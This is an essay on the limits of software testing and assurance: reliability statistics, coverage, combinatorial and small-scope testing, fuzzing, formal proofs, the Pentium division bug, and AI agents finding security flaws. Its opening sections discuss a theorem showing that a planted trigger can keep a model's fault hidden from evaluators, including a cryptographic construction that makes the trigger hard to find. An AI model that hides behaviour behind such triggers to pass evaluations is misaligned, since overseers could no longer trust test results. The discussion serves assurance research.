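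The theorem assumes that the unsafe model's fault never shows on inputs without the trigger. Many ordinary faults come close to this. A car that cannot recognise a snow-covered road, which is one of Srivastava's examples, may drive perfectly well on a dry one. The proof also assumes that a single output is enough to tell the models apart once the trigger is present. This assumption helps the evaluator, so dropping it would not make the tests better at detecting the fault.

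A stronger assumption is that the evaluator knows nothing about how real use differs from the tests. An evaluator can easily learn about snow by looking up the weather where the car will drive, and can then test the car there. A secret trigger that someone has planted is much harder to discover. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and Srivastava says it does not show that typical trained models contain such triggers.

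An evaluator might do better by choosing each input based on earlier answers. Srivastava's bound for this case is (εL/4)(1 − mε), again only about two in a million with the figures above. The proof scatters the triggers at random so that no search strategy can help, but random triggers are as rare in use as they are in the tests. Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a trigger that is common in use but that a searching evaluator is unlikely to find. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. The model receives two numbers and misbehaves if applying the function to the second gives the first. Someone with the key can produce such pairs at will, while an evaluator would have to find one by luck. This works only if the evaluator cannot compute the function and if trapdoor one-way functions exist, which is believed but unproven.

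Srivastava gives another theorem for inspectors with a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal state to detect, with some errors, whether the trigger is active. The number of samples they need depends on the probe's accuracy, not on ε. But these inspectors can also sample inputs from real use, which the black-box evaluator could not. With about 740 such inputs and a reliable way to score the outputs, the black-box evaluator could estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, without a probe. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of realistic samples than for the value of inspection.

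### Starting with confidence in the design

Littlewood and Strigini's observer knew nothing about the program before the test. Real assessors usually know a good deal, and the best statistical case for modest amounts of testing uses that knowledge. Suppose an assessor has examined a design and concludes that there is a probability P that it contains no fault capable of causing the failure in question. If it does contain one, it fails on each demand with some unknown probability q. As Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, set out, the chance that the program survives n demands is then

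P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n.

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. A program that is 90% likely to be free of faults is at least 90% likely to survive any number of demands. To be 90% sure that a program with faults would survive 10,000 demands, an assessor would have to show that it fails on no more than about one demand in 100,000.

Clean tests improve on this. If the program has passed a tests, the chance that it will pass b more is

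[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(a+b)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^a].

The assessor still doesn't know q, but Strigini and Povyakalo showed in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013) that the assessor can find the worst value and use that. A single clean test would prove that the program had no faults if q were 1, and the faults would hardly matter if q were almost 0, so the prediction is lowest somewhere in between. The researchers also proved that no more complicated assumption about q makes the prediction worse. This method is called conservative Bayesian inference because it updates a prior belief with evidence and takes the most pessimistic answer consistent with both.

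The table applies their formula to a long test with no failures. The top row uses Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior information, and the other rows give the worst case.

| Prior confidence that the design has no faults | Chance of no failure for as long again | For 10 times as long | For 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 50.0% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
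| 90% | 97.4% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the benefit of prior confidence as a factor of ten. After n hours without failure, an assessor with no prior information can give even odds of another n. An assessor who was already 95% confident that the system had no faults can expect it to run for another 10n. In the bottom row of the table, 95 of the 96.4 percentage points come from the assessor's confidence before testing. The tests mainly address the remaining 5% chance that the system has a fault. If a fault causes a failure every 100 hours on average, a clean run of 1,000 hours is extremely unlikely, so after such a run the assessor can almost rule out a fault that frequent.

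A factor of ten is still far too small to get from a feasible test to 10^9 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore make the claim in stages. A new aircraft type may fly only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing without failure, combined with strong prior confidence, are enough for that year. The first year's flying then supports a claim about the second year, when more aircraft will be in service. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a similar staged release for self-driving cars. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has objected that early users bear more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but argue that the risk is acceptable at every stage if the prior confidence is justified. Koopman accepts the method on that condition and rejects it when it relies on tests and experience alone.

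One failure invalidates the argument because it proves that the design had a fault. P drops to zero, and the worst value of q is then close to 1. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because when a supposedly faultless system fails, engineers do take it out of service, look for the cause and build a new case for the repaired version.

When an assessor has weak prior beliefs, the conservative method can require more tests than ordinary statistics. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many demands a program must handle without failure before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46. An assessor who treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely needs 4,602. A few clean tests quickly eliminate the very high failure rates and leave this assessor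 optimistic, despite an initial expectation that the program would fail half the time. If the assessor instead commits to only a few facts about how likely the different failure probabilities are, and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to 46,861. Conservative inference can therefore make clean tests count for ten times as much or a tenth as much, depending on what the assessor can justify beforehand.

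That justification cannot come from the same tests, because the assessor would then be counting them twice. It comes mostly from inspecting the design and proving properties of it, and from the record of the methods that produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for a nearly complete understanding of how the critical parts work, which they consider infeasible for AI systems based on machine learning. The strongest results of the statistical reply therefore depend on premise 4.

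Prior confidence can also come from the development method, as in Hoare's argument that good methods justify trust in untested cases. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that had met its reliability target on all of its previous n products. Starting from ignorance, the chance that it will succeed on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes, which is a useful prior by the table's standards. But the ten earlier products must resemble the new one, and they must be known to have met the target, which takes years of use to establish for very reliable software. The industry has been slow to collect such evidence. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false.

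## Coverage measures and the assumption that faults are simple

Developers usually pick tests that exercise different parts of a program, rather than drawing them at random, and they use coverage to see which parts they have missed. They can count paths as well as lines and branches. A path is a complete route through the program, made up of one series of decisions, and *path coverage* is the share of paths that the tests take.

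A program can have full line and branch coverage, pass every test and still contain a failure:

```
x = 1
if A is true: x = 0
if B is true: y = 10 / x
```

Suppose a program checks condition A and then condition B, and divides by zero when both are true. One test makes A true and B false, and another makes A false and B true. Together the tests run every line and produce both outcomes of each condition, and both pass. Full path coverage would have required a test where A and B are both true, because the two conditions create four paths.

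Path coverage soon becomes impractical as a program gains conditions. Thirty independent conditions make 2^30 paths, or about 10^9. Testing them all at a million tests a second would take 18 minutes, but testing the paths through sixty conditions would take about 36,500 years. A loop adds a path for each number of times it can repeat. Even full path coverage can miss a failure, because many different values may follow the same path. For example, the instruction y = 10 / (z − 7) has only one path, and it fails only when z is 7.

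### How well coverage predicts fault-finding

Tests cannot find a fault in code they never run, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is harder to interpret. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew at random from the developers' own tests to make 31,000 suites, with 1,000 suites at each of several sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured how well each suite found faults by mutation testing, in which a tool makes thousands of copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a reversed condition. A suite catches a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

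The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare each suite's coverage with how many mutants it caught. Tau is 1 if the two measures rank the suites in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across suites of all sizes, tau was between 0.79 and 0.95. But a larger suite tends to have higher coverage and catch more mutants simply because it has more tests. Among suites of equal size, the correlation was generally moderate. It was generally low when the researchers counted only mutants in code the suite had run, to measure how thoroughly the suite checks the code it reaches. The results varied by program. When suites of equal size were compared, tau for all mutants fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, and from at least 0.80 to almost zero for Joda Time, a library for dates and times.

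Modified condition coverage is stricter than line coverage, since it requires a test for every combination of the conditions within a decision, yet it ranked the suites in nearly the same order. US aviation rules require a similar measure for the most critical aircraft software, and Inozemtseva and Holmes suggested that this may raise costs without raising quality. Their data are weak evidence for that, because their suites rarely reached very high coverage and aircraft software must reach 100%. Some earlier studies had found that the benefit appears only when coverage is near 100%. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes a similar result by Chekam and colleagues, in which tests detected significantly more failures only at high coverage.

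Holmes later joined Chen, Gopinath and others in objecting to the comparison of suites of equal size. Their paper, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (2020), argued that developers write tests to exercise new features, expose known bugs and sometimes raise coverage, rather than choosing a set number of tests at random. The number of tests and the coverage therefore grow together, so asking which of the two accounts for the faults found is a badly posed question. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) had avoided that question by comparing existing suites across many projects, and found that line coverage best predicted how many mutants a suite caught.

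Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 231 real faults in Java programs. They built suites one test at a time, keeping only tests that increased coverage, and these suites found the faults more often than random suites of the same size. But when they reduced suites that had found a fault to fewer tests with the same coverage, the smaller suites often missed it. Coverage therefore helps testers choose which test to add next, but it doesn't reliably show when they have tested enough.

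Coverage was also a weak predictor of defects in real products, accounting for only 3% to 4% of the variation in defect counts across the 680 measurements that *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) analysed. This may understate the value of coverage, since developers may write the most tests for the code that gives them the most trouble.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines about 101,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 pieces of Java code, each of which had a correct version and a version with a real bug. When the models wrote tests from the correct code, models whose tests had higher branch coverage also tended to catch more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across models. Within a single model's tests, the correlation was usually below 0.2. When the models wrote tests from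 the buggy code, as they would for a developer looking for an unknown bug, coverage only weakly predicted bug detection in every comparison.

In one of their examples, a function was supposed to report that two pieces of text were equal even if the program stored them in different formats. The buggy version reported that they were different. A model that had read this version wrote a test requiring the same wrong answer, so the test passed even though it ran the faulty line.

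Coverage rests on the assumption that running the faulty code usually exposes the fault. That is often true, but not for the division by x, which goes wrong only after a particular earlier decision. The assumption also fails when the fault is a missing instruction, as in the Zune's loop, because line coverage counts only lines that are in the program.

### Testing combinations of settings

The division by x fails when two conditions occur together, and a tester can look for such failures by trying combinations of conditions. This method would be impractical if failures typically depended on twenty conditions. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, therefore counted how many conditions real failures needed. They analysed 329 error reports from a large scientific database that NASA was developing, and compared them with earlier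 data on recalled medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The table gives the share of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions. It uses the versions of these figures in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Conditions needed, at most | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database |
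|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If failures need few conditions, a small number of tests can go a long way, because each test tries many combinations at once. Suppose a program has 30 yes/no settings. They have about 10^9 combinations in all, but only 435 pairs, and eight tests are enough to try all four combinations of values for every pair:

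- In test 1, every setting is "no".
- In tests 2 to 8, each setting is "yes" exactly four times, and no two settings are "yes" in the same four tests. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, which is enough for 30 settings.

Any two settings are both "no" in test 1. They are both "yes" in at least one later test, because two groups of four tests chosen from the same seven must overlap. The two groups are different but equal in size, so each includes a test that the other lacks. The first setting is "yes" and the second "no" in one of those tests, and the reverse is true in the other. The eight tests would therefore catch the division by zero whichever two of the 30 settings controlled A and B.

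Covering larger combinations takes more tests, but still far fewer than testing every possible input. Twenty inputs with 10 possible values each have 10^20 combinations. Kuhn and his co-authors reported that 180 tests could cover every pair of values, and estimated that about 20,000 could cover every combination of four values.

They also noted that the method assumes no fault needs more than n conditions to occur. If that is true, testing every combination of n values is as good as exhaustive testing, provided each variable has only a few possible values and the result does not depend on complicated sequences of events. They added that nobody can know n in advance.

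The assumption has held up fairly well. SBA Research (2019) added more datasets and still found no failure that needed more than six conditions. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in an article also called *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, tried the method on part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 41 versions that other researchers had seeded with realistic faults. Tests of every pair caught only 53% of the faulty versions, while tests of every group of five caught them all.

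The data are biased toward simple failures, because they include a failure only after someone has encountered it and worked out its cause. A failure that needs twelve conditions is less likely to occur and harder to diagnose. Of the 342 medical recalls, only 109 had enough detail for the researchers to count the conditions. Testing and use may also remove the simplest faults first. The medical devices don't fit this pattern, since nearly all their failures needed only one or two conditions even though the devices were already on sale. But in a later set of released network security products, only 17% of failures were triggered by a single condition.

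NIST's handbook also contains evidence that more complicated faults are possible. Among 7,685 decisions in aircraft software, 19 depended on more than six variables, and one of those depended on 19 variables. If that decision led to a fault that only one combination of the 19 values could reach, tests covering every combination of values for any six variables could easily miss it. The failure that halted the computer on NASA's Mars Pathfinder, which Kuhn and his co-authors mention, violates the other part of the assumption because it depended on a sequence of events.

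A failure with a single condition can also be very hard to find. Counted this way, the Zune failure had only one condition, the date, but covering every value would have meant testing every date. When a variable has too many values to test, testers sort them into groups that they expect the program to treat alike and test one value from each. A tester who sorted dates into leap years and other years would probably have missed the fault, since the last day of a leap year needed its own group. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 for a similar reason. Its horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4, and software that converted a number could not handle the larger value. Testers can choose the right groups only if they know something about how the program uses the values.

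### Testing every small case

Many programs work on structures that can grow without limit, such as lists, networks and family trees. The *small-scope hypothesis* holds that most faults in such programs show up in small examples. For instance, a mistake in the code that removes an item from a list will often appear with a list of one or two items. Momtahan states the hypothesis in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* as "most bugs occur at small enough scopes to be checked". The checker for Alloy, a language for software designs described in *Alloy* (Jackson 2019), relies on this idea. It searches every example up to a chosen size for one that violates a claim about the design.

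*Bounded exhaustive testing* applies the same idea to running code. One tool for this, *Korat* by Boyapati, Khurshid and Marinov, starts from a specification with a precondition, which defines the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which defines what must be true of the result. Korat uses the precondition to generate every valid input up to a given size, leaving out duplicates that differ only in unimportant details, and uses the postcondition as the test oracle.

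A search tree, for example, stores items in branches so that a program can find them quickly. Only 15 search trees, including the empty one, can be made with the numbers 1 to 3, and 731 with the numbers 1 to 6. When Korat tested a function that removes an item from such a tree, trees of up to five items were enough to run every line, but catching every mutant that behaved differently from the original took trees of up to six. Small cases were enough here, but full coverage was not a reliable sign that the testing was complete, because the tests reached it before they caught all of those mutants.

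Other experiments support the hypothesis for similar programs. *Etna* (2026), which compares tools for random testing, found that small trees were generally enough to expose bugs in search trees. Larger trees sometimes did much worse, partly because the bugs depended on a relation between several inputs that the tools generated independently. *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) found diminishing benefits from larger sizes in programs in the language Whiley.

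*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related assumption about programs that calculate large arrays of numbers. It examined 226 bugs that a tool had found by comparing individual numbers in the output. Checking just one randomly chosen number exposed 218 of them but not the other eight, so the pattern is only a tendency.

Faults that appear only on large inputs violate the small-scope hypothesis. For example, a program can search a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeating. It often finds the middle by adding the first and last positions and dividing by two. If it stores positions as signed 32-bit integers, the sum can exceed the maximum value of 2,147,483,647 once the list has more than about 1.07 billion items. The program may pass every test on lists of up to a million items and still fail on a very long one.

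Sometimes a proof can replace the hypothesis. Momtahan proposed a theorem that would give, for some claims, a threshold size at which finding no counterexample proves that none exists at any size. Suppose the rules of a computer network forbid certain patterns of connections, and a designer claims that these rules prevent any three computers from being connected in a circle. If a larger network contained such a circle, deleting every other computer would leave three that still obeyed the rules and still formed a circle. Checking every network of three computers therefore settles the claim for networks of any size. No theorem can give such a threshold for every claim that Alloy can express, because no method can decide all of them.

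### Letting the program guide the tests

*Fuzzing* means automatically generating a large number of inputs and watching for crashes or other obvious failures. The simplest form uses random inputs, which can work well. A million random dates would have triggered the Zune's endless loop about 680 times. But random inputs rarely pass specific checks. If a program processes a file only when the first four bytes are a particular code, a random file has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing.

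Feedback helps with this. Many fuzzers record which branches each input reaches, then keep and further modify any input that reaches a new one. If the program checks the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to a new branch, so a fuzzer can try up to 256 values for each byte and pass the check in at most 1,024 attempts. Other tools use different feedback. Chen and colleagues describe Randoop, which builds longer tests only from shorter ones that ran properly. *Fuzzing with Fast Failure Feedback* (2020) presents a tool that uses a program's rejection of an input to rule out many others, without recording branches. That also makes it useful for bounded exhaustive testing.

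Guided fuzzing relies on inputs being able to approach the trigger in small steps, with some sign of progress from the program at each one. The numbers above show how much this helps when both conditions hold. If the program compares all four bytes at once, the fuzzer gets no sign of progress until all four are right, and each random guess has one chance in 4.3 billion. With a secret code of 16 bytes, the chance is 1 in 2^128. Someone who plants a fault can easily hide it behind such a code. Fuzzing also detects only failures it can recognise, so a program that returns a plausible wrong answer will usually pass.

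### Whether simple faults refute premise 3

Combinatorial testing assumes, in effect, that premise 3 is false for the settings it covers. A fault that needs particular values of six yes/no settings causes a failure in at least 1 of every 64 combinations, which is not rare. About 190 random combinations would have a 95% chance of including one that fails. The tests themselves do not show that every fault is this simple. If a tester had chosen eight combinations at random and all had passed, the tester could conclude only, by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, that the failure rate was probably below 31%. The eight tests that cover every pair can support a much stronger conclusion only because the tester assumes that the faults are simple.

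One basis for that assumption is the record of similar software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo suggested that if a type of application had a long history without failures that needed more than four conditions, testers could aim to cover every group of five. This requires no knowledge of how the new program works, so it is an alternative to premise 4. But a record is only evidence that complicated faults are unlikely. NIST calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", yet says in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* that the testing is not guaranteed to find every defect.

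The program's structure can provide a firmer basis for ignoring the other billion combinations. If an engineer reads the code and finds that each part of the result depends on at most two of the 30 settings, then the same eight tests cover every case that matters to each part, and if they all pass, no combination is in doubt.

Premise 3 therefore still holds for some failures, although the evidence suggests that most faults in ordinary software are simple enough for well-chosen tests to find. Ruling out the rest requires an argument about the particular program. The record of accidental faults also offers little reassurance about a fault that someone has hidden on purpose.

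## How understanding predicts behaviour nobody has tested

An argument that rules out untested failures has to start from an account of how the program works. Such an account counts as understanding if it is much shorter than a list of what the program does and the untested cases follow from it. For example, the Zune's date loop runs forever if it reaches a leap year with exactly 366 days left, and otherwise ends. From that sentence, we can work out whether the loop ends for every date from 1980 to 2040 without running 22,000 tests.

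The account has to be short because a person must be able to check and use it. Dijkstra remarked that a theorem with ten pages of conditions is hardly a convenient tool, since anyone who applies it must check all the conditions. In *On the reliability of programs*, he likewise doubted the usefulness of any system that needed a very thick manual.

Familiarity with a program is different from understanding it. Someone who had used a Zune every day for two years knew it well but could not have foreseen the freeze. Familiarity is worth more when an argument supports it. Dijkstra thought that an experienced programmer who finds a simple loop obviously correct is unconsciously relying on a theorem that the programmer once worked out but has forgotten how to prove. Without such an argument, the feeling that a loop is obviously correct is no evidence about untested cases.

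A record of past behaviour is evidence, and the 3/n rule measures how strong it is, but the record applies only to conditions like those it came from. After two years of trouble-free use, an owner would have expected no trouble on 31 December.

A plausible story can be mistaken for understanding. After the freeze, someone might have explained that the player had trouble with leap years. This is true, but it would have explained a freeze on 29 February just as well, and it doesn't predict when the next one will happen. Princeton's account of the loop predicted the next freeze for a single day four years ahead, so it could have turned out to be wrong.

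### One argument for every list

Binary search, the halving method that can fail on very long lists, shows how such an account works in detail. To find an item, the key, in a sorted list of n items with positions numbered from 0, the program does this:

```
low = 0, high = n - 1
as long as low is not more than high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if the item at mid is less than the key: low = mid + 1
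    if it is greater than the key: high = mid - 1
    if it equals the key: stop and return mid
return "not found"
```

Suppose the list is 3, 8, 12, 20, 31, 47, 50 and the key is 31. The first midpoint is position 3, which holds 20. That is too small, so low becomes 4. The next midpoint is position 5, which holds 47. That is too large, so high becomes 4, and the third pass finds 31 at position 4.

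A programmer can show that the method works for every list by using a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. It is therefore still true when the loop ends, however many passes there were. For binary search, the invariant is that if the key is in the list, it lies from position low to position high.

The invariant is that if the key is in the list, it is at a position from low to high. This is true at the start, because those positions cover the whole list. If the item at mid is less than the key, so is every item before it, because the list is sorted. None of them can be the key, so raising low to mid + 1 keeps the invariant true. The same reasoning applies if the item is greater. Each pass either finds the key or shortens the range, so the loop must end. If it ends without finding the key, no positions are left between low and high,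 so by the invariant the key is not in the list.

These few sentences cover every sorted list and every key, which no set of tests could do. But they rely on the unstated assumption that mid always lies between low and high. The average of two whole numbers does lie between them, but a computer has to add them first, and in many languages a sum too large for a signed 32-bit integer wraps round and becomes negative.

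Dijkstra advised programmers to state the arithmetic that a proof relies on. His own small division program needed exact whole-number arithmetic from 0 up to twice the number being divided. Binary search similarly needs exact arithmetic up to twice the last position in the list. Anyone who writes that condition down can see that 32-bit integers violate it once the last position reaches 2^30, in a list of just over a billion items.

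The account also predicts how the program will fail. With 1.5 billion items, the first midpoint is 749,999,999. If the key is in the upper half, low becomes 750,000,000 and the next sum is 2,249,999,999, which wraps round to a negative number, so the program looks for an item at a position that doesn't exist. About half of searches in such a list would fail at the second step, while no search in a list of a billion items or fewer would fail.

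Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described how this fault had survived. It went unnoticed for about nine years in the version he had written for Java's standard library, until it broke someone's program. The same fault was in a version that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in his well-known book *Programming Pearls*. Bloch pointed out that lists of a billion items had been inconceivable in the 1980s. However, Bertrand Meyer noted in *Communications of the ACM* that Bentley had called his proof unfinished by some standards, and had asked how one would prove that the program was free of errors such as word overflow.

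The repair is to compute mid as low + (high − low) / 2, which never exceeds high. Bloch suggested a different repair for C and C++, but had to correct it in 2008 after a reader pointed out that the C standard does not define what happens when low + high overflows. He had concluded in 2006 that proving a program correct is not enough and that "you have to test it too".

### A proof that could not be finished

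Bentley's proof missed a fault because it left out the computer's arithmetic. But an attempted proof can also expose a fault, as one did in TimSort, a sorting routine that Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002. Java and Android later adopted TimSort, and it came to run on billions of devices.

TimSort goes through a list from left to right and looks for runs, which are stretches that are already in order. It then merges the runs, keeping the lengths of those still waiting in a small array. To keep the array short, Peters relied on the invariant that each length must be greater than the sum of the next two. Lengths that obey this rule grow so quickly, from the newest run back to the oldest, that a few dozen are enough for any list Java can hold. Java therefore reserved space for only that many.

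After adding a run, the routine checked the rule only for the last three lengths in the array, and merged runs until those three obeyed it. Suppose the array contains 180, 130, 40 and 30, and a new run has length 50. Because 40 is less than 30 + 50, the routine merges the runs of 40 and 30. The array is now 180, 130, 70, 50. The last three lengths obey the rule, since 130 is more than 70 + 50, so the routine stops. But the first three lengths break the rule, since 180 is less than 130 + 70, and the routine doesn't check them.

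de Gouw and de Boer relate how their group found this in a project that began in 2013. They had proved two simpler sorting routines correct with KeY, a tool for proving properties of Java programs, and chose TimSort as a harder challenge. They could not prove the invariant, and looking into the reason led them to the fault. One violation does no harm, but they worked out how to construct a list with enough of them to overfill the array, and Java crashed when it sorted that list. The smallest such list had more than 67 million items in a contrived order, so ordinary tests had almost no chance of including one. An attacker could construct one deliberately.

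The group repaired the routine by making it check the last four run lengths, and proved with KeY that the new version keeps the invariant. Python quickly adopted the repair. Java's developers kept the old check and enlarged the array instead, choosing its size based on the group's hand proof that the invariant could never fail at two neighbouring runs.

That result was false. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, traced it to a small error in the proof. They found a list that needed space for 50 lengths when Java had reserved 49, so Java's sort could still crash. The group behind that proof had produced two accounts of the same routine, and only the machine-checked one held up.

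A written explanation of correct code can also be wrong. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich (2017) used KeY to prove that the other main sorting routine in Java's library sorts correctly, but found that a loop invariant noted in its source code was false. A programmer who relied on that note when changing the code could have introduced a fault.

### Five wrong entries in a table

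Hardware designers had learned a similar lesson in 1994, at much greater expense. Intel's Pentium processor, released the year before, used a fast method of division. Like long division on paper, the method produces one digit of the answer at a time, but it works in base four, with digits from −2 to 2. A negative digit can make up for an earlier digit that was slightly too large, so each digit needs to be only roughly right. The chip can therefore look it up in a table, using the leading bits of the divisor and of the remainder so far.

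The table had 2,048 entries, and five of them were 0 instead of 2. When the chip used one of those five, it subtracted nothing from the remainder when it should have subtracted twice the divisor, and the later digits could not correct the error.

One entry in 410 was wrong, but a division reaches one of the five wrong entries only after a rare sequence of intermediate results. *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt, 1995) put the error rate at one in 9 billion random divisions. This is a striking example for premise 3, although random testing on a finished chip could have found the fault. By Pratt's figures, a Pentium could perform 9 billion divisions in 75 minutes. Under four hours of random divisions would have had a 95% chance of producing an error, given a reliable and equally fast way to check the answers. Intel's own tests did find the fault in May 1994, but the chip was already on sale.

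Pratt also explained why carefully chosen tests can miss such a fault. Testers who try to exercise every part of a design do not write tests for parts they believe the chip can never reach. If the designers wrongly believed that no division could reach those five entries, testers relying on that belief would have skipped the cases that could reveal the fault.

Intel blamed the Pentium's division error on a script that had failed to copy some entries of a lookup table into the chip. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), based on a reading of the chip's transistors under a microscope, disputes this. It reports that 16 entries are missing, 11 of them with no effect, and that the missing entries match what the wrong formula for the edge of the table would produce. With the right formula, an engineer could have checked the table by comparing 2,048 entries with their permitted values. Testing every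 division of 64-bit numbers would take about 2 × 10^31 tests, even ignoring differences in scale.

Outsiders reached a similar understanding without seeing the design. In October 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his Pentium gave a wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441. Andreas Kaiser then found 23 numbers whose reciprocals the chip computed incorrectly. Tim Coe, who designed arithmetic circuits at another company, noticed that most of the 23 followed a formula involving powers of two, which suggested that the chip divided in base four. He inferred more about the circuit from how rare the errors were, and wrote a simulation of it.

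Coe's model predicted most of the chip's errors, and he found some much larger than Nicely's. The best known of these comes from dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, for which the Pentium gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Coe and a colleague, Tang, also showed that every divisor at risk has six ones in a row at fixed places in its binary digits, and Edelman (1997) gave a new proof of this. Only one divisor in 64 has all six ones, so the other 63 are safe whatever number they divide.

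Two other researchers, Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler, devised a way for software to avoid the fault. Before each division, the program checks whether the divisor could trigger it. If so, the program multiplies both numbers by a constant, which avoids the bad entries without changing the answer. According to Pratt, a Pentium with this precaution never divides wrongly.

Intel and IBM disagreed about how much the fault mattered to users. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet an error once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold a competing processor, suggested that customers might meet one every few days. The error rate depended on the operational profile. Pratt found that when whole numbers below 100 were each reduced by one millionth and then divided by one another, about one division in 400 had an error of at least one part in a million. Intel eventually replaced the chips for anyone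 who asked, at a cost of $475 million.

### Proof in place of tests at Intel

Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), both of Intel, date the company's focus on formal verification of arithmetic to this fault. At first Intel mostly added proofs to a full programme of tests. Later, as Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009) describe in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification*, they made proof the main method of checking the Core i7 processor's execution cluster, which carries out calculations. They used ordinary simulation in the early stages, but dropped coverage-driven testing entirely.

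The cluster carried out more than 2,700 kinds of small instruction, and a single instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs. The engineers used symbolic simulation to cover all the inputs. They gave the circuit symbols in place of particular ones and zeros, and a computer worked out a formula for each output and compared it with the specification. One run covers every value of the symbols, just as a line of algebra shows that (a + b)(a − b) equals a² − b² for all numbers. For circuits whose behaviour depended on earlier events, the engineers also needed an invariant, which grew to about 800 parts.

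Before a chip exists, engineers can test only a simulation of it, which is so slow that it limits how much they can test. A simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two or three cycles a second, while the chip itself ran at 2.66 billion. Even a large group of servers could simulate no more than a few minutes of real use before manufacture.

Three faults in the execution cluster still reached the first chips, the fewest of any cluster. One came from an incomplete specification, one was in circuitry that the engineers had not yet verified, and one was in a procedure agreed between two clusters, which the execution cluster had followed correctly.

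Kaivola and colleagues also found that proving part of a cluster correct saved little testing. Testers list all the interesting situations they can think of and create each one with partly random inputs, hoping to hit others they did not think of. If they skip the situations a proof has covered, they also lose those accidental discoveries. Proof saved work only when it replaced the tests for the whole cluster. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes such verification as standard practice in virtually every Intel Core project of the previous two decades.

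### Flaws that fuzzers missed

Proof is the most demanding use of understanding. An informal argument about the code can also point to a failure that tests have missed, and AI systems have been producing such arguments since 2024.

Google Project Zero (2024) reported an early case in SQLite, a widely used database program. SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 but uses −1 for the row identifier. One function used this number to calculate a position in an array without allowing for −1, so a search by row identifier could make the program write outside the array. An attacker could probably have exploited this. Google gave its AI agent, Big Sleep, a recent change to the code and told it to look for related problems. Big Sleep read the surrounding code and wrote a database query that crashed the program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

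The researchers then tried to find the flaw by fuzzing. They made sure the starting examples contained the necessary keywords, but 150 processor-hours of fuzzing didn't find it. Code coverage gave the fuzzer little guidance, and it seemed likely to succeed quickly only if it started with something very close to the right query. This is only modest evidence against fuzzing, because the fuzzer was poorly suited to database queries. The usual fuzzing set-ups for SQLite had also missed the flaw, partly because they left out the relevant feature or used an older version of the function. The researchers thought a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective as the agent.

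A case from February 2026 is stronger because the failure follows from a fact about an algorithm. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found a flaw in CGIF, a library for processing GIF images. Its code relied on compressed data always taking up less space than the original. GIF compresses images with LZW, which replaces repeated sequences of pixels with codes. In an image with 256 colours, each pixel takes 8 bits and each code takes 9 to 12. If hardly any sequences repeat, most codes stand for a single pixel and the compressed image is larger than the original. The library could then write past the end of the memory it had set aside.

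The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that tests with full line and branch coverage could have missed the flaw, because triggering it requires a very specific sequence of operations. Someone who knows LZW can predict the failure without running the library. Claude also wrote a working demonstration showing that the failure occurs.

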